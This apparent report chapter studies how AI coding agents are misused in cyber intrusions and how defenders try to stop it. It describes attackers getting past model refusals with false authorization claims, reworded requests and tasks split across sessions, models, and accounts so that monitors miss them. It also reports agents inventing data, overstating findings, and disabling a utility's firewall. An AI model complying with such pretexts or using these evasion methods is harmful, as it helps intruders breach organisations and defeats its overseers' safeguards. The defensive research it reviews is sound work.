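Most models refused to attack toy websites but agreed to attack ones that looked like real infrastructure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing every time to never refusing. But the instructions changed between the tiers along with the websites. In the easy tier, a short request asked the agent to exploit any weakness it found. In the medium tier, the request described a security assessment with a defined scope and rules, which the researchers included to keep the agents on the added pages. The models may have responded mostly to this description.

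The models' explanations fit that reading. When Jones and colleagues asked the models why they had complied, the most common reasons included the scope and the rules. In the hard tier, 69% of the explanations also mentioned a defensive purpose, although nobody had stated one. A model's explanation of its behaviour may not identify the real cause, so these answers are only supporting evidence. A cleaner experiment would have kept the wording fixed and changed only the website.

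Only 18 of the 800 medium-tier runs on real websites showed the behaviour Jones and colleagues wanted, in which the agent examined the site before refusing. GPT-5.2 refused 62 times but had examined the site in only 13 of those runs, so its other 49 refusals do not count. The figure of 18 also depends on accepting the red group. Someone who thinks a power company's testers should be able to use an agent would not call the other runs failures merely because the agent complied.

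The results seem to conflict with those of Campbell and colleagues, whose models refused more often when users mentioned authorization. The models and tasks differed, and Campbell and colleagues studied single chat replies. A formal description of an assessment may also look more convincing than a student's remark about a competition. In both experiments, though, the models responded to statements about permission that they could not check.

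### Checking the target before deciding

Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should investigate a target before deciding whether to attack it. The agent would check where the address leads, examine the site's security certificate (a file that helps a browser confirm a site's identity) and read the pages, then weigh its findings together with the user's stated purpose. This should prevent many of the wrong refusals in the easy tier, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the American law against computer intrusion as their reason for not attacking a toy page.

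Such checks take little effort, and agents can already do much of the work. In a separate test, the researchers stopped each run after the agent had fetched the target's first page and asked the model whether the site was real or a test system. In the hard tier, GPT-5.1 Codex Max correctly called the site real 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 95% of the time. Both then completed every task. Recognising a real website does little to prevent an attack unless it also leads the model to stop.

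The checks can also fail because the user often controls the computer the agent runs on, and so can influence what it sees. When Jones and colleagues presented the real sites under local addresses, the models recognised them as real in at most 15% of cases. A more careful agent might find other clues, but the user may be able to alter those too.

Correctly identifying a target does not show whether the user has permission to test it. Even if an agent establishes beyond doubt that a website belongs to an airline, the user may work for the airline, a firm it has hired or a criminal group, and the website looks the same in each case. The framework avoids this problem for red and green targets because it has a fixed rule for each, but the problem remains for yellow targets, where most of the work is.

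Authorization is probably even harder to judge for targets inside a company's network. An agent that reaches an internal file server may find no public address and no page that names the owner, and the server would look the same whether the agent was working for a hired tester or a thief. Jones and colleagues tested only websites and acknowledge that the more serious targets are internal systems, which their method mostly cannot reach.

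### Recovered logs from real intrusions

Intruders have made the same false claims outside the laboratory. In June 2026, researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) described an attacker who had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto someone else's server. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS. According to the researchers' report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

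The attacker seems to have had little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest, from finding exposed services to collecting data. He also asked it to edit a CV that contained his full name. When an agent was reluctant to continue, he could usually persuade it by falsely claiming authorization.

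The logs recorded only ten blocks for policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex. In most cases, the attacker got past the block by rewording his request. The ten blocks do not amount to a refusal rate of 1%, because some sessions involved harmless work and the agents showed reluctance more often than they were blocked. Help Net Security also does not separate refusals by the models from blocks by external filters.

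Most of the blocks came late, when the attacker wanted to make money from the stolen data. The agents often pointed out that this was unlikely to be part of a legitimate test. HEAL Security, summarising the same research, adds that the agents refused when he targeted individuals and families. In both situations the request contradicted the claim of authorization. A company that hires someone to break into its network does not normally ask them to plan the sale of its data. The earlier requests to find and use weaknesses did not contradict the claim, because a hired tester would have asked for the same things.

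Even in the last stage, the model did not refuse every request. The attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling access to the companies' networks. The logs do not show whether he made any money. He already had the data by this stage, so a refusal could limit the damage to the companies but not prevent the breach.

The copy of Claude Code he used had belonged to a software developer, and his files contained other stolen copies. Checking who owned the account might therefore have been misleading too, since the owner was probably a legitimate user.

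Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports on three further cases, which Gambit Security published in August 2026. Gambit sells security services and has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks are serious, although its findings also include mistakes by the agents. In one case, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in intrusions at six organisations. During one intrusion, Claude recognised that it was working on a live system whose owner had not confirmed authorization, and it refused to continue. The operator repeated the request in a new session with a false claim of authorization, and Claude complied.

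Claude's refusal was close to what Jones and colleagues recommend. Claude had looked at the target, understood that the system was real, and stopped. But its conclusion evidently did not carry over to the new session, where it relied on the operator's claim instead. Memory that lasted between sessions might have helped, though the operator could have deleted it if it was stored on his own computer.

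The same operator's victims included an Australian energy utility, which would probably count as a red target under the Cybersecurity Refusal Framework. Claude tried to change the settings of the utility's firewall, which controls traffic into and out of its network. After several attempts failed, it uploaded an edited configuration, and the firewall became unreachable. A rule against attacking power companies would have applied regardless of what the operator said about permission, as long as the agent identified the victim.

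Gambit's second case was Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for files containing passwords and other credentials. Its operator built the main tool with Codex and Claude Code, and falsely told Codex that the work was for an authorized exercise. Between April 5 and May 23, 2026, the operation collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 computers. A request to build such a tool is even harder for the model to judge than a request to attack a named company, because a scanner for exposed passwords has defensive uses and the agent may not see any victim while it writes the code.

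The third case is less informative about refusal. An attacker used a program called RAGE, apparently written largely by AI, to break into servers and mine cryptocurrency on them. While running, the program used advice from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Later in August, Gambit described another ransomware group, Aurora. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the group ran Claude Sonnet through the coding agent Cursor against ten victims in April and May. The agent did not always succeed. Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*.

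Researchers learned of all these cases because attackers left files exposed or lost control of them. More careful attackers may use agents differently, and attackers who gave up after a refusal would leave little to find. The logs therefore show that false claims of authorization can work, but not how often they do. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on a separate collection of exposed logs, also describes attackers using AI to write malicious software. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports from the same research that attackers easily got around the models' safeguards.

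The OALABS researchers do not recommend broader refusals, arguing that these would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models. This is plausible, but the attackers in most of these cases chose commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI although others were available. If those models are more useful to them, having to switch would hinder them.

### Deciding without knowing who is asking

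Since permission is so hard to establish, a developer could judge the requested work instead of trying to infer permission. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They hold that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from a request alone. Most of them work at Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute funded part of the research.

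One of their examples is a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused it with one introduction and agreed to it with another, although the requested actions were identical. Linder and colleagues asked security experts to ignore the introduction and rate the request on five points:

- How much of an attack the model would carry out: a meaningful part.
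- How much harm the attack could do: a moderate amount.
- How much expertise the work demands: a low to moderate level.
- How much it could help a defender: only a little.
- How often legitimate users would ask for it: rarely.

A developer can turn these ratings into a policy. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its potential for harm is low and its benefit to defenders is at least moderate, so the model would refuse to copy the passwords even if the user claimed to have permission. A more permissive policy could use all five ratings.

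The underlying trade-off is easier to see in a simplified formula, which is not part of the paper. Let $m$ again be the malicious share of similar requests, $B$ the benefit of helping a legitimate user and $H$ the additional harm from helping an attacker. Helping is worthwhile on average if

$$(1-m)B > mH$$

If 1% of requests are malicious, as in the earlier illustration, a model should help unless the harm $H$ is more than 99 times the benefit $B$. A routine scan of a company's own code easily meets this standard. Erasing access logs may not, even if few of the people who ask are criminals, because legitimate users gain so little from it. Cases are difficult when both $B$ and $H$ are large, as with a working exploit for a serious weakness. A defender may need the exploit to prove that the weakness matters, but an attacker can use it to break in.

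This approach accepts some wrong decisions about individuals to get a better result overall. The model will help some attackers if the policy is permissive and refuse some authorized testers if it is strict. Linder and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy for users whose identity the company has verified, which moves part of the decision outside the model.

The ratings are also partly subjective. Linder and colleagues describe them as expert judgments, and their experts disagreed about how much skill one data-extraction task required. Estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were especially subjective because each expert relied on personal experience. A developer would need a way to produce the ratings automatically for every request, which the paper does not provide.

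The ratings may also miss the important difference between a model explaining a step to a person and carrying it out on a live system. Linder and colleagues mention this distinction as a possible addition, but they see a larger problem in rating each request separately. An intruder can divide an attack into small requests that each contribute little, as the operators behind GTG-1002 did.

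## How a harmful operation is divided into harmless-looking tasks

A model decides whether to refuse a request based on its context, the text it receives with each call. Refusal training can teach a model to react to signs of harm in that text, but the harm in an intrusion may lie in how separate steps fit together. Administrators routinely list the services on a server or check whether a password still works. An intruder may need the same tasks done, and a model can't tell from either request what the other is for.

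Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this kind of attack, called a decomposition attack, in logical notation. If $h$ is a harmful goal and $q_1,\dots,q_k$ are the requests, then

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{ for every } i$$

The requests together are enough to achieve the goal, but no single request is.

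When an operation is divided into tasks, a person or program has to keep track of the results and choose the next step. If this happens outside the model and each step starts a new session, the model never receives the plan. Better judgment would not help much, since a human expert who read only one of the requests could not recognise the operation either.

Some operations are hard to divide this way, because a few of their steps look harmful by themselves. In the OALABS logs, for instance, most of the blocks came when the attacker wanted to profit from stolen data. Dividing the work can also make an operation less effective, because a sub-agent that doesn't know the goal may overlook an important result.

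### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule shows how much information a developer loses by judging each step separately. Take a group of users of whom 1% are malicious, and let each step in an operation be 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. These numbers are invented, but a ratio of 1.2 represents a very weak clue. The odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 99, and each step multiplies them by 1.2. After $n$ steps,

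$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{1}{99}\times 1.2^{\,n}, \qquad P_n = \frac{\text{odds}_n}{1+\text{odds}_n}$$

One step raises the probability of a harmful operation from 1% to 1.2%, which no developer would act on. Judging twenty such steps together multiplies the odds by about 38 and raises the probability to about 28%. A monitor that judged each step separately would estimate 1.2% every time.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that once we know whether the user is malicious, one step doesn't help predict another. Real steps are often related. Anyone who scans a network will probably read the results next, whether honest or malicious, so the second step adds little evidence. If the other nineteen steps followed automatically from the first, the probability would stay at 1.2%. If the twenty steps together gave only as much evidence as ten independent ones, it would be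 about 6%. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence, because two steps may each be common among honest users but rare in combination.

A developer can combine the evidence only by linking the steps. If the attacker spreads the twenty steps evenly over five accounts, a monitor that follows each account separately puts each one at about 2%. Linking sessions and accounts is therefore as important as reading each request carefully.

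Even a 28% probability would justify a closer look but not a ban, since about seven in ten users with such a record would be honest. With these numbers, the probability passes 50% only at the 26th step, and by then an intruder may already have the data.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation divided in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to GTG-1002, which the company considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

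The human operators chose the targets and built a program around Claude Code. This program recorded the progress of each intrusion, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions. Claude served both as the coordinator, which divided an intrusion into technical tasks, and as the sub-agents that carried them out. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation and the sub-agents had no access to the wider malicious purpose.

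Dividing the intrusion into small tasks explains the sub-agents' behaviour better than the coordinator's. The coordinator must have received more of the plan than the sub-agents did, because it had to divide up the work. But the operators had claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. A coordinator that believed them could have seen the whole sequence of tasks and still taken it for a penetration test. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Anthropic's account does not show whether the division of tasks or the false claim of authorization would have worked alone.

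Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People gave approval before Claude moved from reconnaissance to breaking in, before it used stolen credentials to reach other systems, and before the final removal of data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking into a network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator's part took five to 20 minutes. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic treats this speed as proof that people were not directing each action.

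The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic to the operation. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This fits the Bayes example, in which a long record reveals what single steps do not. But the record took time to build up, and some intrusions had already succeeded.

Claude also made the operation less reliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported having credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

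### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. Organisations outside that group still cannot check whether GTG-1002 attacked them. Murray (2025) made the same complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

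Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. Klein gave CyberScoop some of these details. He said the hardest part of the system was the program that people built around Claude, and that Claude could not go from listing a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the list. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have required a team of about ten, though it still needed a human operator.

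The figure of 80 to 90% therefore covers only the tactical work done after people had built the program. Anthropic says it analysed the operation's speed, request volumes and patterns of activity, but does not publish the calculation.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also questioned the attackers' motives. She found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a major American model when it could have used a private one, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. Klein pointed to similarities with earlier Chinese operations and to the choice of targets, and said he could not disclose all of the evidence. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. If Saade is right, we can learn less about detection from the case, because a group that wanted to stay hidden might have been harder to catch.

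Murray was not surprised that Claude Code could do the work, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble programming. When he asked it directly for a program to carry out hacking, it refused. Both observations fit the argument from decomposition well. He also suggested that Claude's unreliability might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

The critics mostly question how much the AI contributed and who was behind the campaign. Anthropic was well placed to observe how the operators divided the work because it could examine their use of Claude, but outsiders cannot verify most of its account.

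Klein's remark about the program agrees with what Anthropic found later. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to coordinate models and tools, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The need for orchestration may be a temporary barrier, because someone who has built an orchestration program can reuse or share it. Espionage with Claude has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

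### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

An attacker can split an operation among several models. David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because a model that refuses harmful requests may still solve the harmless parts of a harmful task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) extended this argument to several models and tested it in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They reasoned that many malicious tasks contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so a capable model that refuses harmful requests can do the difficult part and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the harmful one.

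One experiment used 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, nearly always refused these tasks. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose weights anyone can download, rarely had the skill to complete them. Neither model succeeded much more than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Claude received only requests without harmful content. Dividing the tasks helped little when either model handled both parts, so the gain came from combining the models.

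Another experiment used 130 tasks that each called for a hacking script. The table shows the percentage success rates in both experiments. The single-model figures come from asking directly for the harmful result.

| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Flawed program | Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
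| Flawed program | Llama 2 70B | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Flawed program | Mistral 7B | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| Flawed program | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 0 | 31 |
| Hacking script | Mistral 7B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | 11 | 2 | 22 |

The jump from about 3% to 43% was the largest. With Llama 2 13B, the combination still failed nearly every time, probably because the weaker model could not handle its own part. Mixtral could already write many of the flawed programs alone, so Claude added only six percentage points. A capable model seems to help an attacker most when the weaker model can do the harmful part of the task but not the difficult part. If models that comply with nearly everything become good enough to do both, attackers will have less reason to use one that refuses harmful requests.

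These success rates are approximate. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results because experts would have cost too much. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt admit that some of them struggled to check the code without a language model's help. They argue that the differences are too large for judging errors to explain. Their argument is convincing for the jump to 43%, but less so for the hacking scripts, where Mixtral's rise from 11% to 22% is 14 more successes in 130 tasks.

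The argument does not depend on the exact rates. Training Claude to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have prevented the combined attacks, because none of the requests it received was harmful. Anthropic could have stopped them through refusals only by making Claude turn down ordinary programming work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output. They also conclude that developers should test models in combination and repeat the tests as new models appear.

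### Monitors that read whole sequences

Developers can use a separate program, called a monitor, to read the model's activity and flag suspicious patterns, instead of relying on the model to refuse. Researchers often measure monitors by their AUC, a ranking score that Campbell and colleagues also used to evaluate predictions of refusals. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on fragments of difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity. The harmful fragments came from questions that leading models refuse, and the harmless ones from questions they answer. Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of only 0.60 when it read one fragment at a time, compared with 0.71 on harmful questions that were disguised but not divided. Fragments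 remained harder to detect after it was trained on examples of the same attacks, which raised its AUC to 0.76 on fragments and 0.89 on disguised questions.

The researchers then gave the monitors a memory of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, which a model read together. The AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A record of earlier requests seems most useful to a model that can work out how they fit together. Even then, many harmless requests from the same user made the monitors much less accurate. The method also assumes the company can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

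A different approach records what a user has obtained. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, start from a list in which experts have divided each known type of attack into its components. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components it has supplied. If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, with a 1 for every component present and a 0 for the rest, the user's total record is

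$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_m$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or", so once any session has supplied a component, it stays in the record permanently. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components of any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests for the same component do not change the record.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 simulated user histories, using the same language model in each. A monitor that judged every session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. The first monitor was right in 96.2% of the cases it flagged, and the other two were only slightly less precise. Most of the improvement came from combining sessions, and Magnet's method of combining them added only three percentage points.

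Magnet had a clearer advantage when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor that kept 20 messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The study covered only two types of harm, phishing and an incendiary device, and assumed an attacker who used one account and did not adapt to the monitor. Magnet also cannot detect an attack unless an expert has listed its components.

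A monitor has to compare different users' activity to find an attack spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that scores each request by itself, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. Because this happens rarely, about 99% of the traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

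The researchers hid simulated attacks among ordinary conversations. With ten ordinary conversations per attack, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of the attacks, while a standard monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With 100 ordinary conversations per attack, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%. Both then wrongly flagged 1.47% of the ordinary conversations, or about 400 out of 27,200. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so a company might face many more false alarms for each attack it caught.

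The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. Six people who knew exactly how it worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, and the researchers used the weaknesses those testers found to improve it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the monitor still does not solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can hide some of the evidence.

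Pramod and colleagues studied timing more closely, using about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. On divided tasks, a monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that read the whole conversation. Even the lower score is much higher than Llama Guard's 0.60. A likely reason is that their monitor read what the agent did, and a later action, such as sending out stolen passwords, can reveal the purpose even when the original request does not. Each attack took place within one conversation, so the study did not test the monitors on attacks spread across sessions.

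A good monitor should raise its first alarm after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack is complete. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best monitor did this in only half of the attacks. The one with the highest AUC caught 96% of the attacks at some point, but its first alarm fell within this window in only 17% of them. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can still stop an attacker, so the low scores may understate the monitors' usefulness, but an early alarm also gives an investigator less evidence to justify a ban.

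Many monitors also raised alarms when the agent refused. With most of the models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent declined the first openly harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A company looking for malicious users might reasonably want these alarms, since someone whose request has failed may try again in another session.

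None of these experiments required a monitor to distinguish an intruder from an authorized tester. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, for example, counted every attempt to exploit a system in a capture-the-flag exercise as misuse. They did this so they could run realistic tests, not because they thought a model should refuse such exercises. Under this rule, their monitor only had to distinguish hacking from ordinary programming, which is easier. When a penetration tester and an intruder take the same steps, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so even a complete record of those steps adds almost no evidence about whether the person had permission.

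## How ordinary tools supply the functions of an attack

Penetration testers and intruders take the same steps partly because they use the same tools, most of which have nothing to do with security. An agent that can run commands, open web pages and read files has what it needs to repair a company's website and most of what it needs to break into one. Such an agent has no separate attack component that training could remove.

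The table lists six common kinds of tool, each with a legitimate use, a use in an intrusion, and the stages where that use mainly occurs.

| Tool | Legitimate use | Use in an intrusion | Main stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line (typed instructions to a computer) | Installing updates on a server | Operating a system after breaking in | Privilege escalation, lateral movement |
| Code execution | Testing a new program | Testing whether a suspected weakness is real | Initial access |
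| Browser | Checking that an online shop works | Examining a victim's login pages | Reconnaissance, initial access |
| Web search | Looking up how a product works | Learning which products a victim uses and who works there | Reconnaissance |
| File access | Finding and editing a document | Finding valuable data and copying them | Collection, exfiltration |
| Public security-testing software | Finding a client's weaknesses in an authorized test | Finding a stranger's weaknesses | Reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation |

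Only the last row contains software made for security work, which its makers publish so that defenders can test their own systems. Leaving it out of a commercial coding agent would achieve little, because an agent that can run commands can run any program the user has installed.

According to Anthropic, the GTG-1002 campaign relied overwhelmingly on this public software, including network scanners and password crackers. The operators wrote little malware. Most of their programming went into MCP servers that connected existing tools to Claude, letting it run commands on another machine, control a browser, analyse code and check whether a suspected weakness was real. Anthropic concludes that offensive capability increasingly comes from coordinating widely available tools, and less from technical innovation.

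Attackers sometimes use programs already on the victim's network instead of bringing their own, a practice security specialists call "living off the land". An organisation's administrators need software that lists user accounts, copies files and connects to other machines, and an agent that can use a command line can use that software too.

### What the model contributes

A person or a model still has to choose which of these tools to use, read the result, correct errors and decide what to do next. The model in the earlier programming example did all of this to fix one failing test.

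Claude did similar work for GTG-1002. It catalogued hundreds of services on some targets' networks and picked out valuable systems, such as databases. A scanner can list the services, but it can't identify which ones a spy would care about. Claude later tested stolen credentials across systems and worked out what each credential gave access to. Anthropic also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

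Because the model can make these decisions, the operator can leave the details to it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects are linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They often gave Claude only a general goal, such as using a stolen credential to get into a company. The agent then examined the company's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and kept working until it had finished. According to Anthropic, the operators often may not have understood the systems they were attacking. One intrusion went from a stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

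### Three campaigns and the people behind them

How much people still do varies between campaigns. Anthropic connects the espionage actor GTG-20006 with Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as The Insider notes. GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and makers of military drones, among others. AI agents compiled lists of targets from public sources, set up websites and servers for phishing (tricking people into giving up access), ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator mainly revised the written instructions for the agents.

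GTG-20006 also used its own malware, so ordinary tools did not meet all its needs. But agents did much of the work of maintaining that malware, in the way a programmer fixes a failing test. They checked whether security products recognised the malware, changed and rebuilt it if so, and checked again. When a defender publishes a new way to recognise a piece of malware, this normally creates days of work for the attacker. If agents can repeat this cycle unattended, the attacker has much less work to do.

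Part of Anthropic's account has outside support. The Insider reports that Microsoft had already found in August 2026 that AI helped conduct a significant portion of the group's operations.

GTG-10007 gave agents a larger share of the technical research. Anthropic believes the group's Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of the several operators as undergraduates, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the research as the work of those two students. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took data from an education company and a government agency in Southeast Asia.

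The group's agents looked for unknown weaknesses in network and security products. They translated a product's software back into readable code, formed a hypothesis about a flaw, wrote a program to test it and ran it on a copy of the product in the group's own laboratory. If the test failed, they revised the program and tried again. One such workflow identified more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in a month. Agents often overstate their findings, but the group did confirm several weaknesses in one major security product.

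Other agents mapped the networks of foreign governments, and a lead agent divided large jobs among sub-agents. The agents kept target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so they could resume their work. People developed the workflows, used the results and took a more direct part in intrusions. The agents therefore worked most independently on research, which people could do lawfully on products they own, and less independently on the intrusions, which were plainly crimes.

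The third campaign took place in Mexico between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security found that attackers had broken into nine government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Gambit's technical report, as summarized in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*, Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands.

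The 75% is a share of activity, so a command that lists files may count as much as the one that gave access to the network. It is also weak evidence of how closely people directed the work. Each prompt led to about five commands, close to the four tool calls that followed the programmer's single request, and 1,000 prompts over two and a half months average about 13 a day. The attackers seem to have stayed involved throughout, whereas GTG-1002's operators mostly reviewed results and gave approval.

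The attackers used GPT-4.1 to summarise stolen data. They built a 17,550-line program that sent the material to the model, which produced 2,597 reports about data from 305 servers. They then gave the reports to Claude. Summarising documents is one of the most ordinary uses of a language model, but here it helped the intruders understand what they had found and decide what to do next.

Live Science reports that Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to write some of the tools. The attackers needed about 40 minutes to get past its safeguards, and it still resisted some requests afterwards. Refusal training slowed the attackers down, but Claude did most of the remote work.

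### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report are not typical. Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader. Guru and colleagues matched the accounts' activity with ATT&CK techniques and recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

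The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, people used Claude less to build malware and somewhat more to work inside a network. Observations of account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, while observations of attack capability development fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that even people with little skill are moving from preparation to live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise.

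About 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, which fits the idea that an ordinary coding agent is enough for offensive work. But the study found no statistically significant difference in risk scores between people who used only the chat interface, only Anthropic's API or only agentic coding tools. If access to tools made a large difference, one might expect the users of coding agents to score higher.

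The three groups do not cleanly separate agents from chats, because a person can copy a script from a chat and run it by hand, and a person who uses the programming interface can build an agent on it. The score also measures how concerning an account is, not whether an attack succeeded. Still, the result suggests that a developer could not remove most of the risk by restricting one product.

The low rate of lateral movement is a second reason for caution. Only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network, and this tactic made up 0.7% of all observations. Fully autonomous intrusions therefore seem to have been rare in this sample. Most people used Claude to prepare, for example by writing malicious programs or making them harder to detect. In most cases, then, people used Claude Code's tools to write and test software, which is what the tools were built for, but the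 software was meant for attacks.

The accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Lateral movement was the technique most strongly associated with high risk, partly because the scoring gives such hands-on techniques a high weight.

The number of techniques an account used was less informative. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-scoring accounts used more than 30. Across the sample, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). A list of GTG-1002's techniques would not distinguish it from dozens of less serious cases. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, for which ATT&CK has no entry.

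These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic detected, so they exclude people who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. The 80% might also partly reflect where Anthropic finds misuse most easily.

### Why programming skill carries over

The tools are ordinary, and hacking also requires much of the same skill as programming. This overlap in skill makes it difficult for a developer to train a model that programs well but hacks badly.

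A programmer debugging a program notices behaviour its author did not intend, guesses the cause, tests the guess and reads the result. A security researcher looking for a weakness does the same, but also asks whether the behaviour would let someone do something without permission. The function in the earlier example left out the last day of a period, which only made a total wrong. In a program that checks visitors against a list of people to keep out, the same mistake would skip the last name and let that person in. A model that can find the first error has most of the skills it needs to find the second.

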